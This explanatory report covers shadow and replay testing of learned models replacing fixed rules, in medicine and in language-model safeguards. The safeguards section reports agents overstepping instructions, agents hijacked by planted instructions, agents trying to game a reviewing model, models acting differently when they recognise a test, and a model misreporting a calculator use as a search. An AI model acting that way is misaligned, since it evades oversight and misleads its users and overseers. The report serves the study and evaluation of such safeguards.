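The AI missed fewer blocked arteries and raised fewer false alarms than the criteria. It found 143 blocked arteries that the criteria missed, and missed seven that they found. It avoided 455 of the criteria's false alarms but raised 188 new ones. One of the seven patients it would have left unprotected was a 62-year-old man with a score of 0.49, just below the cut-off.

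Both methods missed the same 217 of the 467 blocked arteries. Discrepant analysis, which treats every agreement between the methods as correct, would have put the AI's catch rate at 98 per cent. The AI actually caught 52 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the criteria. Both rates are low partly because ambulance crews had already taken the most obvious cases straight to specialist care.

Two American studies looked at patients whom doctors already suspected of having a blocked artery. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) covers 304 cases in which staff in Houston had called out the emergency heart team. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (Hellerman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 451 cases at Stony Brook in New York, and counts the AI's result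 as positive only when its confidence was high. Some of the Stony Brook paper's totals conflict, so its figures are approximate.

| Study | Patients | Disagreements | AI right | Criteria right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 24,511 | 793 | 598 (75%) | 195 (25%) |
| Houston | 304 | 100 | 82 (82%) | 18 (18%) |
| Stony Brook | 451 | 88 | 67 (76%) | 21 (24%) |

In Houston, the AI found 166 of the 186 blocked arteries, while the criteria found 127. The AI also correctly raised no alarm for 86 of the 118 patients without a blocked artery, compared with 61 for the criteria. The two agreed in 204 cases and were both wrong in 34 of them, more than the roughly 20 expected if their errors had been independent. The Houston sample leaves out blocked arteries that no doctor suspected, which are the ones a better alarm would ideally find.

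All three studies are replays, so they do not show whether the model would work on a hospital's live feed. They also compare it with criteria that doctors do not apply mechanically. In Sweden, software measured the ECGs and applied the criteria with no human check, while the doctors on duty had ignored most of the false alarms. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* reports an earlier test by the model's developers that included specialists. The criteria caught 32.5 per cent of blocked arteries, the specialists 73.0 and the AI 80.6, so the AI's lead over the specialists was much smaller than its lead over the criteria. At the low cut-off used in that test, the AI also raised more false alarms than either.

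A better rule would also narrow the gap. Lindow and colleagues tried a longer set of written criteria that caught 41 per cent of the blocked arteries but raised more false alarms than the standard criteria.

A registry study of 1,032 American patients compared the AI's readings of ECGs with the staff's original readings. According to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, the AI identified 92 per cent of true cases, compared with 71 per cent for standard reading, and would have cut false call-outs of the heart team from 42 to 8 per cent. Like the Houston study, this one included only patients for whom staff had already started the emergency procedure.

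Three of the Swedish study's authors own shares in Powerful Medical. The company ran the model for both the Swedish and Houston studies, but without knowing which patients had blocked arteries. The consistent results make it hard to dismiss the model's advantage over the written criteria. Finding out whether using the model saves lives requires trials in which doctors see its output.

### When treatment hides the danger

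An artery that was blocked during the ECG may be open by the time doctors take X-ray images of it, because the clot has dissolved on its own or the patient has received clot-dissolving drugs. A correct alarm would then look false. Cooper and colleagues therefore also counted an open artery as a true case if it showed signs of a recent clot and the patient's blood contained a very high level of troponin. Damaged heart muscle releases this protein, which stays in the blood after the artery reopens.

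Many dangers on a ward leave no such evidence. Nurses often use an *early warning score*, which adds up points for abnormal pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other signs, and they call a doctor when the total passes a limit. Suppose a hospital wants to replace this score with a learned one, so it runs the learned score silently and counts an alarm as correct if the patient later goes to intensive care.

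In a hypothetical example, 100 patients would end up in intensive care if nobody intervened. The points-based score triggers an alarm for 60 of them, and prompt treatment keeps 45 of those 60 out of intensive care. The learned score would have flagged 78 of the 100.

| Invented example | Would need intensive care if untreated | Go to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| **Both fire** | 48 | 12 |
| **Only points-based score fires** | 12 | 3 |
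| **Only learned score fires** | 30 | 30 |
| **Neither fires** | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | 100 | 55 |

The learned score gave a correct silent alarm for 48 of the patients whom the staff treated, but 36 of those alarms now look false because the treatment worked. The points-based score is distorted more. It caught 60 per cent of the patients in danger, but by the hospital's measure it caught only 15 of 55, or 27 per cent. By the same measure, the learned score caught 42 of 55, or 76 per cent, close to its true 78 per cent. The learned score therefore appears to lead by 49 percentage points, although its real lead is 18.

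Of the 12 patients for whom only the points-based score raised an alarm, nine never went to intensive care, so a reviewer who relied on outcomes would conclude that the alarm was usually unnecessary. The more effective the treatment given after an alarm, the more often the alarm looks unnecessary. Judging by outcomes also favours candidate models that differ from the old score. A model that flagged only the patients the old score did not flag would seem to raise very few false alarms.

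The problem continues after a learned score takes over, because its alarms then lead to treatment. Corbin and colleagues warn that such models can appear to be "victims of their own success", and that retraining them on the resulting records can do more harm than good. The new model would learn that patients with dangerous signs usually recover, but not that they recover because they were treated.

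Hospitals can reduce the distortion by counting both urgent treatment and intensive care as signs of danger. But a nurse may give fluids only because the alarm sounded, which would make a false alarm look correct. Independent reviewers can avoid this problem by judging only the record up to the alarm, though the result then depends on their opinion.

Corbin and colleagues' system can also withhold a model's output at random, which allows the same weighting that Stripe uses for payments. Withholding is easier to defend for a new alert of unknown value than for an established alarm.

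### Whether to act on a silent alarm

Kwong and colleagues describe the silent trial as a minimal-risk setting because the model cannot influence anyone's care. But if a researcher watching the log sees a warning of a heart attack that the ward staff have missed, a phone call may prevent a death. The researcher should not withhold that call merely because the trial did not cause the danger.

The best argument for hiding a model's flags from doctors during a trial is that nobody yet knows whether the flags are reliable. In the first kidney trial, the model flagged every scan, so the flags carried no information. Acting on them could have led to invasive tests for healthy infants. Waiting also did little harm in that trial, since doctors were already following the children over months.

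In the Swedish ECG study, by contrast, the AI would have raised 331 alarms that the written criteria did not if the five hospitals had been running it silently at the time, and 43 per cent of the patients concerned had a blocked artery. Of the 243 patients with blocked arteries whom the AI flagged, only 21 had X-ray imaging of their arteries within 90 minutes. Once a hospital has evidence this strong, it is difficult to justify leaving such alarms unread until the trial ends.

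A hospital could have a doctor outside the treating team read the ECG whenever the AI flags it and the criteria do not. The doctor would call the ward only if the ECG and the patient's notes suggested danger, so the decision would not rest on an unproven model. Over the 20 months of the Swedish study, this would have meant reading about three extra ECGs per emergency department per month. This would be impractical for a system that flags up to a third of prescriptions, unless the doctor or pharmacist read only the most serious alerts.

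Some teams may prefer to hide the output until the trial is over, so that nobody has to ignore a warning they have read. This protects the comparison and is reasonable for a model with no record on live data. But it doesn't help the patients, and it becomes harder to defend as evidence for the model accumulates. A team can decide before the trial how many warnings would have to be confirmed correct to end the silent period early.

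Intervening also distorts the evidence, as ordinary treatment does, so the team has to log each call and have reviewers judge those cases from the record from before the call. Less evidence is lost with a blocked artery, because follow-up imaging will usually show whether the alarm was right.

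## Replay and shadow tests of language-model safeguards

Products built on language models also started with hand-written safety rules. The simplest is a keyword filter, which blocks any message containing a listed word. It has the same weakness as the keyword rule for Texas crash reports. A filter on the names of dangerous chemicals also blocks chemistry homework. Coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a user's computer, also need rules about actions. A list of permitted commands lets some actions run automatically. For the rest, the agent shows an *approval prompt* and waits for the user to click yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, shows this prompt in manual mode before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

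An approval prompt is a rule that fires almost every time, so users come to approve it routinely. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, and by August the figure was 97 per cent. Most of those actions were probably harmless, but someone who approves dozens of prompts a day may also approve a dangerous action.

### Replacing the approval prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a learned replacement. A second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and decides whether to allow the next action. Fixed rules still let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without this check. The classifier uses a fast filter to flag doubtful actions, then a slower step to reason about the flagged actions.

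| Test set | Actions | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real actions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but also lets through dangerous actions the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to.

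The 17 per cent miss rate is the most realistic in the table but also the least precise. It is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. The false-alarm rate has a smaller problem. If Anthropic counted all 10,000 ordinary actions as harmless, some of the 40 or so that the classifier blocked may have been real dangers.

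OpenAI has made a similar replacement for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted set of folders and network connections, and has to ask before going outside it. A second model now answers those requests instead of the user, and the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested this model on requests that OpenAI employees had approved, and it approved 99.1 per cent of them. This figure measures agreement with the employees' decisions, so the other 0.9 per cent could be false alarms or dangerous actions that the employees had let through.

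Real sessions contained too few dangerous actions to measure how often the reviewer missed them, so Trębacz and colleagues tested it on artificial examples. The reviewer stopped 90.3 per cent of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It stopped 99.3 per cent of actions by agents hijacked through an attacker's planted instructions, but only 90.2 per cent when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Researchers often agreed that the additional missed actions were not serious enough to block, so the miss rate depends heavily on which actions count as dangerous.

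#### Testing the users

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on user approval itself. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of an approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's answers on the same commands. The published figures imply these four cells:

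| Dangerous commands | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refuses** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approves** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were independent. Anthropic could count these shared misses because it had planted every command. They could not be identified from an ordinary shadow log.

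The experiment includes no harmless commands, so it does not measure false alarms. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a real project. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction, but users chose their own mode, and the comparison excludes sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

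### A month of shadow traffic

Anthropic uses other classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers still write rules by hand, but they use them to train the classifiers. They describe in plain language what the model may and may not help with, then generate training examples from that description.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a new version of the classifiers in shadow on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, 87 per cent lower than the first version's 0.38 per cent. But the figure includes all flagged queries, some of which may have been harmful, so it is an upper limit on false alarms.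 The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the previous generation a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent on live traffic, which would make the reduction just under a third.

The shadow month provided no miss rate, because nobody knows how many unflagged conversations were harmful. Cunningham and colleagues measured misses through *red-teaming*, in which a developer has people attack its own system. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, the attackers found one serious weakness. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, a rate that would give 3.7 in 198,000. If the new system were no better than the old one, attackers would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence of improvement. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, although attackers learn from one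 attempt to the next.

### Deployment Simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a form of replay that forecasts how often a new language model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one just after a user's message, and discard the rest. The new model writes the next reply, and another language model checks it for each kind of unwanted behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast rate for that behaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real replies to measure how accurate the forecast was.

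The study uses about 1.3 million conversations and covers 20 behaviours, such as lying about tools and producing hateful content, across four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts. They froze the new ones after release but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

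OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. Hateful content is a typical example. GPT-5.2 had produced it in 17.8 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1, and the actual rate was 39.0. The forecast was right that the rate would rise, but it was too low by a factor of about 1.6.

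#### How good the forecasts were

In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, or 92 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 64 to nearly 100 per cent. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in seven. All 13 cases concern forbidden content, and the real rate in each changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older method in 16.

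Nobody knows before release which rates will change substantially, so the result for large changes overstates what a developer can rely on. A simpler forecast for GPT-5.4 is that every rate will stay as it was under GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer than this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better overall. It came closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates really changed. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

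OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 600,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour of that frequency at least once. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse have to work on much rarer events.

Realistic conversations do help with a problem particular to language models, which may behave better when they recognise a test. When asked to tell real use from tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. It classified nearly 100 per cent of conventional tests correctly.

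#### Simulated tools for agents

Replay is harder for agents because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the response to each action. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services.

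They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. To measure realism, they had another model compare real and simulated versions of a session and pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation had no additional information, and 49.5 per cent when it had all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. But GPT-5.4 both produced the simulated responses and judged the sessions, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

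#### What carries over to replacing a rule

Deployment Simulation compares one model with another and, like Uber's drift check, measures only overall rates. A team replacing a keyword filter would therefore also need to review individual cases where the filter and the new model disagree. The stored conversations may also be incomplete, because some may have ended or changed course when the old filter blocked a message.

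The frozen forecast is also easy to apply to language-model safeguards. Before release, the team can write down how many messages it expects the new filter to block each week, then compare that with the actual number.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also checked their simulation by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again and comparing the results with its real behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system. Without those differences, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The check suits rules even better, because any difference between a keyword filter's replayed and logged decisions means something is wrong with the replay.

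### When a check stays silent

A shadow run can find faults that isolated tests miss. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested upgrades to the software of a simulated robot arm, many of them deliberately faulty. They ran the upgrades in an isolated sandbox and then in shadow beside the active version. The sandbox found 60 per cent of the regressions detected, and the shadow run found the other 40 per cent. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying, a fault that appeared only under the timing of normal operation.

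That operation was itself simulated, and the researchers chose the faults, so the percentage could be very different for real agents. The 40 per cent is also a share of only the faults that at least one of the two tests detected, so it doesn't account for any that both missed.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a shadow test on an AI agent system that Wu runs to write reports. Wu built a check for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible but false text. Five hand-written rules screen each report, and a language model judges only what a rule flags. On the first live run, a rule against repeated filler text fired on star ratings that about ten sources legitimately repeated, and Wu fixed the rule the same day. The check then fired on nothing for 26 days in shadow and another 12 observed days when it could trigger alerts.

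The 26 days without an alert are useful evidence about false alarms, because the check raised none. If days are independent and conditions stay the same, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of days with a false alarm is about 11 per cent.

The silence provides no such limit on misses. Suppose the period contained *k* real faults and the check catches each with probability *r*. The chance of complete silence is then:

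(1 − r)^k

If *k* is zero, this equals 1 for every value of *r*, so a perfect check and a disconnected one produce identical logs. Wu committed in advance to reporting a silent period as an absence of evidence, and lists the check's precision as undefined.

Before activating the check, Wu discovered that the setting meant to switch it on never reached the program. On the first active day, the check's verdicts arrived too late to change the scores. Tests on stored examples gave more information about missed faults. The hand-written rules caught all six faults of known kinds and none of four new kinds. A developer can get similar evidence from a live system by planting known faults, as Anthropic did with its testers' prompts.

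### Why shadow results expire

A shadow run records how people behave under the old safeguard, and they may behave differently under the new one. Claude Code's approval prompts had already changed users' habits. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written their own rules to let some commands run without approval, and most of them had rules that permitted almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also had overly broad rules.

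Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so the classifier has to judge commands that never reached an approval prompt under the old system. A shadow test based only on past prompts would miss those commands. Users who no longer have to approve each step can also leave an agent working for hours, and it may attempt things that would not have come up in a short, supervised session.

The agent also reacts to the reviewer, which it would not do in a shadow run. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer denies seven requests, and in four of those cases the agent continues by a safer route. OpenAI also watches for agents that try to game the reviewer.

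Attackers, like fraudsters, adapt when refusals take effect. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. A measured miss rate can therefore go out of date even if the classifier does not change, while the false-alarm rate on ordinary users' messages may stay accurate for longer.

Ordinary use changes too. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions. The researchers suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations.

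More shadow traffic can update a false-alarm rate, but updating a miss rate requires new attacks. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after the safety company Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others Anthropic had not seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

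## Trials in which the learned model acts

A shadow run does not show how people will respond to the model, what its actions will lead to, or how much work its alerts will create. To find out, evaluators have to let the model act in some cases and compare them with cases in which it does not.

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for medicine. A model that changes what doctors do is an intervention on the patient, so hospitals should judge it by what happens to patients. Even an accurate alarm doesn't help if it reaches the nurse after the nurse has already called the doctor. Joshi and colleagues still recommend silent trials.

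### Three ways to hand over control

In a *randomised trial*, researchers randomly assign cases to the candidate model or to the existing rule or usual care. With enough cases, the two groups will be similar in every other respect, including unmeasured ones, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck must come from the model. Hospitals often randomise whole wards, because a nurse who gets alerts about one patient may also watch the others more closely. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every ward eventually gets the model, in a random order.

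In a *crossover trial*, each participant uses both systems, one after the other, usually in random order. Comparing people with themselves greatly reduces the effect of differences between people, so a small trial can be informative. The design works for blood sugar, which can be measured again under the second system, but not for survival.

In a canary release, the candidate model controls a small share of live cases, and engineers compare the rate of harm in that share with the rate in the rest. If they pick the share at random, the release is a randomised trial with groups of unequal size. If they start with one quiet city or the company's own employees, any difference may come from the place or the people rather than the model.

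### An insulin controller that copies its predecessor

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, but too much can make their blood sugar dangerously low. An *artificial pancreas* links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a program that sets the dose. One established kind of program uses a mathematical model of the body to predict how glucose would respond to different doses, picks the best dose, and repeats this as new readings arrive. Because this takes a lot of computing for a device the size of a pump, researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to reproduce such a program's doses, much as engineers compressed the ACAS X tables.

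University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a crossover trial of the network and the original program. Fifteen adults spent 20 hours on each system at a hotel, keeping to their daily routines as far as possible. Their glucose was in the target range 86 per cent of the time with the network and 87 per cent with the original program, a difference of about 12 minutes in 20 hours. The network needed about a sixth of the computing.

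Agreement on stored data could not have established this. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review from 2026, reports that 99 per cent of the small automatic doses from a later and much smaller version of the network differed from the original program's by less than 0.0317 units of insulin. In a system that doses every five minutes, errors of that size in the same direction would add up to about 9 units a day, a substantial part of what many adults use. In a live trial, unlike a replay, glucose falls when the network gives too much insulin, so the network can respond by giving less, and time in range shows whether those corrections work.

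The same review reports no differences when glucose was below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the bottom of the target range. This is the most reassuring of the agreement figures, because extra insulin is most dangerous when glucose is already low.

*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor and colleagues, 2025) tested the smaller version, which takes up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500. Six adults used it for a week in ordinary life and spent another week on their usual commercial systems. Time in range was 66.4 per cent with the network and 63.3 per cent with usual care, and time below range was 1.6 and 0.9 per cent respectively. Six people are too few to conclude much from either difference. Nobody had a serious adverse event, but by the exact form of the rule of three, the risk per person in such a week could still be as high as 39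 per cent.

This second trial compared the network with whatever system each person already used, so a difference could come from the network or from the design of the program it copies. The same is true of the larger trial in *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, which had 34 adults and adolescents. The 15-person trial, despite its size, is still more useful for learning whether the network is a safe substitute for the original program.

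### Clinical alerts

Hospitals have many rule-based alerts and a growing number of learned ones. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, looked for randomised trials of systems that warn staff when a patient is getting worse, and found none that compared the two kinds directly. They could only compare each kind with usual care and estimate the difference between them indirectly. An odds ratio below 1 in this table means fewer deaths.

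| Comparison | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based alerts v. usual care | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
| Learned or statistical alerts v. usual care | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Learned or statistical v. rule-based | 1.34 | 0.41 to 4.11 |

The last interval ranges from a large benefit to a large harm. A hospital that replaces its rule-based alert today has essentially no randomised evidence about whether more or fewer patients will die, however well the new model performed in shadow deployment.

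#### CONCERN

The most encouraging single trial was of CONCERN, a learned alert based on what nurses write in patients' records. It is not in that table because it included intensive-care units as well as ordinary wards. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model gave its warning up to 42 hours before other systems did. The trial tested whether staff would do anything useful with those hours, by giving the alert to some hospital units while others continued with usual care.

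NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that 0.55 per cent of patients died in the units with the alert and 0.95 per cent in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. The trial had about 60,000 admissions but only 74 units. Patients on the same unit share nurses and routines, so their outcomes are slightly correlated, and the formula for the effective number of judges applies to them too. With a correlation of only 0.001 (an invented figure), 60,000 admissions would carry about as much information as 33,000 independent ones. AMIA, the American association for medical informatics, reported that the risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower in the units with the alert after statistical adjustment, and that patients there went home more than half a day sooner. The investigators have since corrected the result for length of stay, and Yin and colleagues give the corrected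 reduction as about 4 per cent.

In the CONCERN trial, the risk of death fell but unexpected transfers to intensive care rose, so a hospital that tracked only transfers would have concluded that the alert did harm. Silent trials often count such transfers as a bad outcome, but once an alert is live, an increase may mean that staff are acting on it sooner.

#### A null result

CoMET, a trial published in 2026, compared hospital beds with and without a display of the model's risk estimates. The display did not improve patients' outcomes. But staff moved 11 per cent of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and Yin and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias because staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker. The investigators dropped patients from the analysis when they moved, which probably removed some of the sickest patients from the beds without displays. That would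 make the display look less useful than it was.

The moves suggest that the staff wanted the display for the patients they worried about most, and no one could have predicted this from a silent trial. The staff may also have worried about those patients before they saw anything new on the display, in which case an accurate display would change little.

#### Small effects from accurate models

A Thai emergency department tested a learned sepsis alert whose discrimination was 0.93, clearly better than three rule-based scores. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent, and the median wait fell from 50 minutes to 46. Staff there were already quick, so even a perfect alert could have saved little time, and a slower hospital might gain more even with a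 less accurate model.

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study from 2026, shows the opposite pattern. Hospitals introduced a learned alert at different times. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 6.7 per cent of patients died with the alert and 9.8 per cent without it, and the reduction was 22 per cent after adjustment. Yet neither intensive treatment nor stronger antibiotics came significantly sooner. An alert presumably saves lives by speeding up treatment, so the evidence that deaths fell is stronger than the evidence for how the alert would have prevented them. The delays may be hard to measure, or the hospitals may have improved in other ways over the same period. Adjustment cannot fully remove the effect of such improvements unless the starting dates are random. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical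 Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, have published the plan for a stepped-wedge trial of a similar alert with random starting dates.

### How large a canary release has to be

Suppose a rule leads to harm in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and engineers want to know whether the candidate doubles that rate. After 10,000 decisions by the candidate, they would expect one harm if the rate is unchanged and two if it has doubled, a difference that chance could easily reverse. After 100,000 decisions, they would expect 10 or 20. If they withdraw the candidate at 16 or more harms, they will wrongly withdraw one that matches the rule's rate about 5 per cent of the time and catch one that doubles it about 84 per cent of the time.

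If the candidate makes 1 per cent of the decisions, it makes 100,000 for every 10 million the whole system makes. If the harm is ten times rarer, the trial needs ten times as many decisions.

| Harm rate under the rule | Candidate's decisions | All decisions, at a 1% share | Time at a million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 10 days |
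| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 million | 1 billion | 2.7 years |

A small canary release is therefore good at catching crashes and slow responses, the problems that trigger Uber's automatic rollback, but poor at catching rare harm. A card company could meet the requirement in the middle row in ten days, but would then have to wait two months for disputes to come in. A hospital system that makes 1,000 decisions a day would need 27 years.

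Giving the candidate a larger share of decisions produces an answer sooner but puts more people at risk. With an even split, about 400,000 decisions in total would be enough. The candidate would have to make about 200,000 of them, compared with 100,000 in the 1 per cent release, because the rule would make far fewer decisions and its rate of harm would be less certain. If the candidate doubled the harm, it would cause about 20 extra harms before anyone could be reasonably sure, compared with 10 in the 1 per cent release.

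#### Looking at the results early

Engineers rarely wait for the planned number. They look at the dashboard every morning, and each look is another chance for luck to produce an alarming or flattering result. With a conventional 5 per cent test and no real difference, five evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one false conclusion to about 14 per cent, and ten looks to about 19 per cent. (It would be 40 per cent if the ten looks were independent, but each one includes the data from those before it.)

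Trial statisticians handle this by dividing the 5 per cent chance of a false positive among the looks. In one common scheme with five looks, a result at the first look counts only if luck would produce it no more than about five times in a million, while the limit at the last look is 4 per cent, close to the usual one. Yin and colleagues applied boundaries of this kind to trials in which sensors continuously monitored patients' vital signs. The 927 patients available were 11 per cent of the number needed to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths, and the results were far from conclusive.

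In a canary release, it makes sense to withdraw the candidate model on weak evidence of harm, but to expand the release only at sample sizes fixed in advance. A team that withdraws a harmless candidate by mistake loses some time. A team that checks the harm rate every day and expands as soon as it happens to look acceptable may expose everyone to a dangerous model.

### When chance should not decide

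Some trials would require withholding help from people who need it. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues faced this problem in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, 2024). Tenants facing eviction there can ask the county to pay the rent they owe, and the county works through its waiting list in order of arrival. The candidate model instead ranks every tenant with a recent eviction case by their risk of becoming homeless, whether or not they have asked for help, and picks the top 100, about as many as the county can assist in a month.

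On past data, about 20 of the 100 people the model picked went on to use homelessness services within a year. Vajiac and colleagues then ran the model in shadow on a list drawn up in September 2022, and 22 of the 100 people it picked went on to use those services by the following August. This confirms the result on past data and makes a serious data leak unlikely, but it does not show that a learned model is necessary. A simple rule that ranks tenants by how recently they used homelessness services found 15 in 100 on past data. With only 100 people, the model's shadow result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14 to 31 per cent, a range that includes the simple rule's 15 per cent.

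The county had helped 12 of the 100 in the ordinary way, and 4 of those 12 (33 per cent) used homelessness services anyway. Of the other 88, 18 (20 per cent) did. This comparison can't show whether the help worked, because the numbers are tiny and people who ask for help may be in deeper trouble than those who don't. The other 8 people who received help may have been false alarms, or the money may have kept them housed. If it kept all 8 housed, the model was right about 30 of the 100.

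The shadow run therefore shows who was at risk, but not who would have benefited from assistance. Many people at the top of the model's list had a history of homelessness and mental health crises, and one rent payment may do less for them than for a tenant who has lost a job. But only about 3 in 100 people picked by the closest stand-in for the waiting list later used homelessness services. The model's list would therefore still prevent more homelessness as long as assistance was at least a seventh as effective for the people on it as for those the stand-in picked.

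But replacing the waiting list with the model would also take help away from some people. The model identified 55 per cent of the people who became homeless again, but only 4 per cent of those who became homeless for the first time. In one group that Vajiac and colleagues examined, more than 80 per cent of the people who received assistance had never been homeless. A trial would have to follow every tenant facing eviction, since counting only those on the model's list would miss anyone who lost their home because the county had stopped using the waiting list.

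Vajiac and colleagues planned such a trial but were uneasy about it because some eligible applicants would get nothing. Baumann's thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes the study but mentions no trial result in its summary, and the question appears to be open.

One alternative is to use variation that already occurs by chance. In Chicago, researchers compared people who called a helpline when money was available with people who called when it had run out. The first group was 76 per cent less likely to become homeless within six months. This method does not deny help to anyone who would otherwise have received it, but it covers only people who call, and most of the people the Allegheny model would add never call. Joshi and colleagues accept methods based on ordinary records when randomising is impossible, provided that researchers test how much an unmeasured difference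 between the groups could change the result.

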